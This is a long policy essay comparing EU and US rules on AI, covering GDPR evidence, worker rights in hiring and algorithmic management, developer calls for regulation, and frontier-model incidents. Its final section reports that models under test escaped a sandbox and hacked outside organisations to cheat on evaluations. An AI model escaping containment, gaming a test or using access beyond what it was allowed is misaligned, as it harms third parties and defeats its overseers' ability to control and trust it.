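People do react in advance, judging by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Like the AI Act, it covers many industries, uses terms that companies must interpret for themselves and threatens fines based on worldwide turnover. It is the closest precedent, and economists have had several years to study it.

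*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store held about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. The rate of new app entry fell by 47.2%. New apps take a while to show up in such data, which can make recent entry look lower than it was, so the researchers compared only apps they had found within the same number of quarters after launch.

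Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so few people can have missed them. The apps that were never released matter more, because developers cannot predict which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run users would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

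The study's weakness is that it had almost no unaffected apps for comparison. The GDPR applies to any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer lives, so the researchers mostly had to compare apps before and after the law. But other things changed in 2018 too. That August, for example, Google tightened its technical requirements for new apps. Entry of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which suggests a common cause, but Apple had begun to reject more apps built from templates.

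A survey of 650 German app developers in the same study gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who had stayed in business, so it probably understates the damage. It shows that the law caused some of the losses, though not necessarily the loss of a third of all apps.

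*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2021 study of venture capital by Jia, Jin and Wagman, used a better comparison. It compared the change in the number of deals in EU companies after the law took effect with the change in the US over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that hit both markets, such as a fall in share prices, but not the effect of other events that affected only Europe.

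*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that monthly EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. It was largest in the first six months and only partly lasted through the next six. Deals in companies that sell to consumers had already dropped significantly before regulators could enforce the GDPR.

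The 2025 follow-up by Jia and colleagues separated American investors from European ones. EU deals led by Americans fell by 20.63%, while deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Americans also joined deals led by European investors more often. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) estimates that Europe lost about $1.6 billion a year in American investment, though the decline eased over time. The Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group, supported two of the four researchers.

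These effects are large for a single law, but much smaller than the gap in venture capital between the EU and the US. Since 2013, EU venture capital funds have raised about $794 billion less than American ones, or very roughly $70 billion less a year. A loss of $1.6 billion is about 2% of the yearly figure. That percentage is only a guide to scale, because it compares cross-border deals with fundraising, but the GDPR clearly did not create Europe's shortage of capital.

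How much of this would carry over to the AI Act depends on the company. AI start-ups tend to be young and dependent on data, like the companies that lost the most under the GDPR. Investors also disliked not knowing what GDPR compliance required, and they face the same problem now because the standards for high-risk systems are late.

On the other hand, the GDPR covers almost every business with European customers, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to a list of uses. The GDPR reduced income as well as raising costs. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. The AI Act does not restrict how most companies earn money. A fall in investment of the size Jia, Jin and Wagman found is therefore plausible for start-ups that sell hiring or credit-scoring software, but much less so for those that make video games.

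### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have often had to wait for AI products that Americans were already using. The best-documented delays come from laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international launch | GDPR |
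| Meta AI | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Digital Markets Act |

The Digital Markets Act is an EU competition law that makes the largest platforms open some of their features to rivals. Apple said this could endanger its users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's delay as an admission that the new features would shut competitors out. A company fighting a law has a reason to blame it for delays, and a regulator has a reason to deny responsibility, so neither account is good evidence of how long Apple really needed.

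Meta also kept its Llama models that handle both images and text out of the EU in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its specific problem was with the GDPR, not the AI Act, which was about to enter into force. It was unclear whether the GDPR let Meta train models on Europeans' posts.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the most prominent threat to leave the EU because of the AI Act. In May 2023 he said the company might stop operating there if it could not comply. He took this back within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice.

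The Act's bans have also removed some products, as intended. The recorded delays show that loosening the AI Act would not have brought ChatGPT back to Italy any sooner, but they are poor evidence about small companies, whose abandoned products rarely make the news.

### What uncertainty costs in America

US export controls caused the most abrupt loss of AI models in Europe. In June 2026, they forced Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, and all customers, including those in Europe, lost access for 19 days.

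Analysts at the risk consultancy RANE warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad. Americans usually make that argument against European rules. It applies here because a foreign bank that builds its customer service on an American model now has to plan for suddenly losing access to it. The bank might keep a second supplier ready, which costs money, or choose a model that it can download and run on its own computers, and many of the best of those are Chinese.

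The studies of the GDPR suggest that investors dislike unclear rules, and a framework the government keeps secret is less clear than a vague law. A developer can at least pay a lawyer to interpret the AI Act. But nobody has measured how much the events of June cost. Investors may think a few weeks' delay is trivial beside the profits from a leading model, but it would not be trivial for a small developer with one product and six months of cash.

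Differing state laws are the other source of uncertainty in the US. S&P Global (2025) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would leave the federal government $600 billion better off between 2026 and 2035. The money would come from cheaper government purchases and from higher tax revenue due to a boom in productivity. The figure is not an estimate of the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, and it assumes that state laws are holding the boom back.

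Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, wants Congress to pass a federal framework, partly for the sake of consumer trust. The AI Act's defenders make the same argument, which is no better tested in America than in Europe.

### What developers ask for

By late 2026 the heads of several American companies wanted binding rules, including some that the AI Act does not contain. If rules mainly held developers back, the leading ones would presumably ask for fewer, as many did in 2023, when 150 European companies signed a letter against the AI Act.

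Anthropic's chief executive had already called for compulsory tests in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the dangers he wanted them to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
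- outsiders must test the models and audit the companies
- independent evaluators must work inside the companies with access like an employee's
- a speed limit must prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely
- companies must develop the most capable models at a pace that safety work can match

The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block a model's training or release. The AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the market but has no equivalent of the waiting period. Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

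Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low, quotes this position with approval in his commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He also quotes Amodei's view that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued.

Other companies asked for limits at the same time. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a shared ceiling on how far AI may surpass humans until developers prove that their safeguards work. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Any of these companies could slow down without a law, as Anthropic had just done by delaying the start of training on its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may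 lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to want a rule that binds the others.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small, specialised models that companies build for their own use. He had said in September that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU will have both from 9 December 2026, when its stricter product liability rules begin to apply alongside the AI Act.

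Sacks is right about fixed costs, as the credit-scoring example shows, but the strength of his argument depends on where the law sets its threshold. In October he attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

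A rough calculation supports him. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. Reaching the threshold would therefore take

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds

of work by one chip, or about 7 million hours. At a rent of $2 an hour, the final training run would cost around $14 million, and newer chips should make it cheaper. Salaries and failed experiments come on top, but a well-funded start-up can afford that. The AI Act presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, so the objection applies to Europe too.

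Congress could protect start-ups by adding a revenue threshold, as California and New York have done, but this would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and alter.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to test than the complaint about costs. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had faced this charge before. His plan would suit Anthropic in some ways, since the company already works with embedded evaluators and competitors would have to catch up. But companies that write their own regulation usually want protection from state laws and lawsuits, and Amodei doesn't ask for either protection. A compulsory wait between models would also most restrict the companies with the strongest models,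 including Anthropic.

People who want stricter regulation share some of Sacks's suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine *The New Republic*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators can adopt Amodei's proposals without using his draft, but they would then have to decide for themselves which companies the law covers and who chooses and pays the evaluators.

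## What each system gives workers

Two 52-year-old accountants, one in Hamburg and one in Columbus, Ohio, apply for jobs on the same evening. Both employers use the same software, which reads CVs, scores applicants and rejects those with low scores. By the next morning, both accountants have received a rejection email that gives no reason.

Other applicants may have been better, or the software may have learned from past hiring that people who graduated in the 1990s rarely got the job. Age discrimination in hiring is illegal in both countries, so the two accountants have similar legal rights, but their chances of finding out whether anyone broke the law are very different.

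### What the employer must do first

The Hamburg employer already has several duties, most under laws older than the AI Act. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, requires it to tell applicants what data it collects and why, and to say so if software alone makes the decision. Usually it must also assess the risks to applicants in writing before it starts processing their data.

If staff have elected a works council, the employer needs the council's agreement to guidelines for selecting people. A 2021 reform confirmed that this applies when AI helps draw up the guidelines. The council may bring in an expert to examine the software at the employer's expense. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

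In German companies with more than 20 employees, the employer also needs the works council's approval for each hire. The council can see the applications of people the employer turned down, so it could notice if nobody over 50 gets an interview. But fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council, and most small firms have none.

The main protection the AI Act has added for workers so far is a ban on using AI to read emotions at work, in force since February 2025. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, so employers may not use video interview software that scores a candidate's enthusiasm from their face or voice. The ban covers only conclusions drawn from biometric data, so software may still judge the tone of a covering letter.

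The larger change comes on 2 December 2027, the postponed date when CV-screening software becomes high-risk. AIPOWW's *European Union*, a University of Essex overview of AI rules and work, quotes the explanation in the Act's preamble that hiring systems "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", including against certain age groups. The software's provider cannot use the exception for minor tasks, because the software profiles people.

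From then on, the employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide on their applications, and must assign a competent person to oversee the system. Under Article 26(7), an employer must also inform its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on its staff. This duty would benefit the accountant in Hamburg only if she got the job and the same software later ranked her for promotion.

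Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, sums up the Act's demands on employers as informing workers and ensuring human oversight. This omits a few smaller duties, such as following the provider's instructions, but employers do have to do little compared with providers. A private employer, unlike a public body, does not have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

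Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states require more of employers than the Act does, and Spain already does so. Since 2021, Spanish companies have had to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of any algorithm that affects hiring or working conditions, whether or not it would count as high-risk under the Act. The Act also leaves the rights of German works councils unchanged.

In Ohio, no federal law requires the employer to tell applicants about the software, test it for bias or consult anyone. The employer must not discriminate, and it must keep its application records for a year. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law at work, had published guidance warning that an employer could be liable for a biased AI tool even if it had bought the tool from someone else. The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January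 2025, within days of Trump's return to office.

The guidance was never binding, and the statutes it explained have not changed, but careful employers have lost a free explanation of what the agency expects. A month later the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise, withdrew a memo on how electronic surveillance could violate that right.

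### What the applicant can find out

Under the GDPR, the Hamburg applicant can ask for the data the employer holds on her, including her score, and the employer normally has a month to answer. She has stronger rights if the software alone rejected her, because the GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions with effects this serious. Where it makes an exception, she can usually ask for a person to reconsider, and she can demand meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that to meet this duty a company must explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, and that sending a formula is not enough.

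An employer probably can't avoid these rules by having a manager click "confirm" on every rejection. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. A very quick rejection is decent evidence of heavy reliance.

A manager who reads the CVs as well as the scores would face much less legal risk. The AI Act should narrow this gap. From December 2027, Article 86 gives a rejected applicant, like a rejected borrower, the right to ask what part the software played in the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, as long as it was based on the output of a high-risk system. The employer does not have to show her how the software scored other applicants, so she still could not see whether older applicants did worse.

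The Act may not cover an employer's software at all. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that some tools employers use fall outside the Act's definition of AI. These could include a program that only follows a rule somebody typed in, such as rejecting anyone whose degree is more than 25 years old, even though it discriminates more openly than a trained model would.

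The exemption for systems already on the market is a bigger gap. In 2028, an employer using one of these systems could reject a job applicant without giving her any of the information the Act newly requires, and she would have to rely on the GDPR.

The Ohio applicant has no general right to his score or to a reason. A bank would have to give him reasons for refusing a loan, but an employer doesn't have to give any for refusing him a job. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 might help him. Under that law, an employer that wants to reject someone because of a report from an outside company must first show the person the report, and the person can dispute mistakes in it. Congress had credit histories and criminal records in mind, but in January 2026 job seekers sued Eightfold, which sells hiring software, arguing that its scores are reports of the same kind.

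The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of such scores in 2024 but withdrew it in May 2025. If a court adopts the argument, American applicants would gain access to their scores under a decades-old law. Supporters of relying on existing law could fairly claim this as a success, though it would have required a lawsuit.

The Ohio applicant's position improves if he sues and the case survives the early stages. American courts let each side demand documents and data from the other, so his lawyers could obtain thousands of applicants' scores and look for a pattern. German courts allow much less of this. The Hamburg applicant can learn something about her own case by sending a letter. The Ohio applicant can't learn anything without suing, but he might eventually learn far more than she does.

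### Where the applicant can complain

In Germany, an applicant who suspects discrimination must write to the employer within two months of being rejected, and go to a labour court within three months after that. She needs only to show facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count among those facts. If she would not have got the job even without discrimination, she can win at most three months' salary, which may not seem worth a lawsuit.

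She can also complain to Hamburg's data protection authority for free. In 2025 that authority fined a financial company €492,000 after the company failed to explain why its software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit. From December 2027 she can also complain to the national authority for the AI Act, which does not have to rule on her complaint. The German government intends to give that role to the telecoms regulator.

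The Ohio applicant has 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC, and for age discrimination he can sue 60 days after filing. Proving the case is harder. He will rarely find evidence that the employer meant to exclude older people, so he will probably have to argue disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent. He must show that a specific practice caused the disparity. Under the age discrimination statute, the employer can then defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The defence is harder in race and sex cases, where the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.

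The EEOC now does little with disparate-impact charges beyond accepting them. After Trump's April 2025 order against such cases, the agency decided to close nearly all its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. The workers who had filed them kept the right to sue, but they lost an investigator who could demand the employer's data at no charge to them. This matters most in cases about software, where almost all the evidence is data.

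### Mobley v. Workday

Workers now have to rely on private lawsuits for much of the enforcement the federal government has given up. The most important suit concerns Workday, which supplied hiring software but did not employ anyone involved. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and got none of them. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

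Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. American discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday argued that it was none of these because its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected part of that argument. She ruled that Workday could be directly liable for discrimination as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software.

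In May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action. Applicants aged 40 or over can join if Workday's tools kept them from being considered for a job at any time since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. That summer she extended the action to applicants processed by HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought.

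These rulings decided who could sue and on what legal theory. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and by early 2026 the case had not reached trial and no court had found that it did. The age claims could also fail on appeal, because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age statute's disparate-impact rule protects employees but not outside applicants. Those rulings don't bind judges in Ohio or California, but the Supreme Court often takes cases on questions that divide appeals courts.

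If Mobley wins his case against Workday, the effect could resemble part of the AI Act. The Act makes the provider check its software for bias because one provider serves thousands of employers, and a large judgment against Workday would give every American provider a reason to run such checks. But the court would not have said in advance which checks are enough, and an applicant whom the software rejected in 2020 would have waited many years for an answer.

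### Illinois, California and Colorado

If the American accountant lived in another state, he might have considerably more rights.

| State | What the employer must do | What the applicant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, since January 2026 | Tell applicants when it uses AI in hiring, and avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect | Notice, and two years to complain to the state's human rights agency |
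| California, since October 2025 | Keep data from automated hiring systems for four years | Better evidence for a discrimination claim under state law |
| California, from January 2027 | Give notice before software replaces human judgement in hiring (larger companies only) | A right to ask how the software reached its result, and in some cases to opt out |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Disclose automated decisions and explain rejections | A chance to correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider |

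Illinois also bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The state's ban on discriminatory effects matters more now that the federal government has stopped pursuing such cases, because the state law does not depend on who runs the EEOC.

California's privacy rules resemble the GDPR and have much the same weakness. They apply when software replaces human judgement or nearly does, so an employer can avoid them by giving a manager real influence over each decision. An applicant would then have no right to an explanation under those rules, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act would cover the same case in Germany. Colorado's narrowed rules take effect 11 months before the EU's.

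### New York City's audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Neither the federal government nor the EU requires an outside audit of hiring software. New York employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

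The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The women's "impact ratio" is

21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and can keep using the tool. Publishing that ratio also gives any woman the employer rejected some evidence for a lawsuit, so employers have a good reason not to publish. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, so they would not help the 52-year-old accountant check his suspicion.

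*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tool falls outside the law, which covers only software that outweighs or replaces human judgement. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law.

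The city hardly tried to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people do not show that the software works well, because applicants who never hear about a tool cannot complain that nobody audited it. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by treating all software that profiles applicants as high-risk and requiring providers to register it in a database. But it lets providers of hiring software do the audit themselves, and its enforcement will also depend on authorities that look for violations without waiting for complaints. An authority that relied on complaints, as New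 York City did, would probably miss violations too.

### Managing people after they are hired

Software affects more people on the job than in hiring. Estimates of its use at work vary with the question asked. Desmarais's *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* reports that a study for the Commission found algorithmic management in a quarter of workplaces. It also reports a figure of eight in ten companies from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which counted any automated tool for managing staff. In an October 2026 survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% listed monitoring performance as one of their uses.

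A study by Eurofound, the EU's research agency for working conditions, links algorithmic monitoring of performance to greater strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The link does not prove that the software causes the strain, since employers may monitor most closely in jobs that were already stressful. Aloisi and De Stefano use the finding to argue that privacy law is not enough. An employer can handle its drivers' data legally and still use it to set delivery schedules that leave no time for lunch.

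The EU's strongest AI-related rules for workers cover only people who work through apps, about 43 million of them. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 presumes that these people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell them how automated systems monitor and judge them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists further rights to contest significant decisions and have a person review them.

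Under the directive, only a person may suspend or dismiss a worker, and platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive also bans platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This goes further than the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, which has an exception for medical and safety reasons.

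Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

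*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany had not even published a draft, although its upper house had urged the government to present one before the deadline. Until Germany adopts its own law, a courier in Berlin generally cannot use the new rights against a delivery app. The Commission can take late countries to court, a slow process that can end in a financial penalty. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

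Meanwhile, app workers have had some success with older law. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under the GDPR. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without adequate human review, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

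*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) reports the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, says its policies include human review, and plans to appeal. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The GDPR worked, but enforcement took six years, and the money goes to the state. A driver who lost a month's income in 2020 still has to claim compensation separately.

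American drivers have no federal right to human review. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The company later cleared nearly half of those deactivated of wrongdoing. A few places have acted on their own, including Seattle, which since January 2025 has required app companies to give most workers two weeks' notice and a human review before deactivating them.

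### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The Platform Work Directive does not help a warehouse worker in Lyon whose shifts are set by an algorithm, because he has an ordinary employment contract, but the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act might. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five subjects and aims to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. The commissioner in charge, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to present the proposal in early December 2026. Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) noted in August that the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several.

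In December 2025 Parliament voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, for a resolution calling for rules on algorithmic management, according to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Employers would have to tell workers in writing about any system that manages them, by their first day at the latest. Employers could not collect data about private communications or off-duty time. They would also have to treat a new system that affects pay, evaluation or working hours as a substantial change at work, which would bring in existing rules on consulting the workforce. The resolution does not bind the Commission.

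Unions want stronger protection, including a right to overturn decisions, while employers want less. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, considers jobs in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. The Commission wants both to encourage companies to use AI at work and to protect staff from it, so its proposal may well disappoint the unions.

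The Quality Jobs Act would also take years to reach workers at the warehouse in Lyon. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At the same pace, workers would gain rights under the Quality Jobs Act at the end of 2031, if governments met the deadline this time.

### Whether people use their rights

Most European workers have never used all the rights they already have over workplace software. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) cites an EU-wide survey in which 62% of respondents knew that their employer used digital technology to manage them. Only 18% had received a detailed explanation, 12% had got access to their own data, and 6% had seen the results of the automated analysis.

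These figures don't measure how often employers break the law, since some workers never ask and some software processes little personal data. But the GDPR has applied since 2018, and a right of access that reaches 12% of people does little to balance power between employees and managers. The obvious reason is that asking your employer for your file can feel confrontational. Rejected applicants have less to lose, but also less reason to pursue a request once they have found another job.

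The best argument for collective rights is that a works council can make a request on behalf of all workers, so no individual has to sign it. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German companies, where consulting workers about new technology improved the quality of their jobs and preserved the productivity gains. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and companies that volunteer for such an experiment probably already have good relations with their staff. But the result is evidence against the fear that companies must lose the benefits of their software if they consult workers.

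Collective agreements can add rights that no legislature has passed. UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, has counted 23 agreements in Europe that mention algorithmic management, out of many thousands. Tea Jarc of ETUC told Desmarais that many unions lack the expertise and cannot afford outside specialists. She also called enforcement of the existing agreements "very low", because it often depends on individual employees asking questions. The GDPR has a similar problem.

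American unions bargain for fewer people but have won some unusually specific terms. The Hollywood screenwriters' 2023 contract, which ended a 148-day strike, allows AI but limits how studios can use it. Studios cannot treat AI-generated text as a writer's work, which protects writers' credits and the pay that depends on them. They must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but studios cannot require them to.

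In Las Vegas, the Culinary Union's contracts with the big casino companies, also from 2023, require up to six months' notice of new technology. Workers who lose their jobs to it get $2,000 for each year worked. A unionized hotel cleaner in Las Vegas may therefore have a clearer entitlement than cleaners anywhere else in the US if a machine replaces her, while a cleaner at a non-union hotel in the same city has none of these protections.

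### Losing the job altogether

The casino contracts address the replacement of workers by software, which neither the AI Act nor US federal law regulates. The AI Act controls how employers may use software to select, monitor and dismiss people. If an employer replaces its whole accounts department with software, those rules do not apply because there is nobody left for the software to manage. US discrimination law does not apply either, unless the layoffs fall unfairly on a protected group.

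General layoff laws apply whether or not AI is the cause. Large American employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff but do not have to give a reason. EU employers must first consult workers' representatives and explain their reasons. In Germany, a works council in a company with more than 20 employees can usually also insist on a "social plan", typically with severance pay. Europeans are therefore better protected when their jobs disappear, but these protections predate concerns about AI, and an employer that has consulted properly can still go ahead with the layoffs.

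It is unclear how many jobs AI has removed. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, find little sign of displacement in aggregate data so far, but ETUC reports that AI is already eliminating jobs, particularly in back offices. Both can be right, because losses in a few occupations may be too small to show in national totals, and a company can stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. Goodger and Wierzbicka therefore want the EU to track vacancies for junior staff, among other signals, and to get data from AI companies on who uses their products and for what purposes.

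In the US, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled for that reason. The department would publish the totals. This would remove some of the uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs, but the bill would not give workers notice, severance or a new job. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. It lapses when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

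New York State has tried a smaller version. In March 2025 it added a box to its layoff form for employers to tick if automation was a cause. In almost a year, none of the roughly 160 companies that filed the form, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, ticked it. AI may have played no part in those layoffs, which would fit the aggregate data, but companies also have little to gain from ticking the box, and few managers could say exactly which of several reasons led to a particular layoff. The Senate bill would face the same problem unless the Labor Department defined "because of AI" precisely and checked some of the answers.

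## What each government could do when frontier models caused incidents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, they escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had begun to release one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, a few weeks earlier. The other, more capable model had not been released.

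On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Meta's Muse Spark also got into outside systems during an evaluation, according to a legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

The EU and US rules both focus mainly on the release of a model. The AI Act puts duties on providers that place models on the EU market, and Trump's June order invites developers to show the government a model before outside partners get it. These models did their damage during the companies' own tests, so it is unclear how much of either set of rules applies.

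### What the Commission knew

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

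Both accounts may be true. A company's report to the AI Office is normally confidential, so Benifei could have read about the breach online after officials already knew.

Tech Policy Press points out that the Commission could do little with the information in July anyway, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. Its procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Until then, the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the office planned to continue these discussions and use formal powers where they proved insufficient.

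### Which incidents a company must report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

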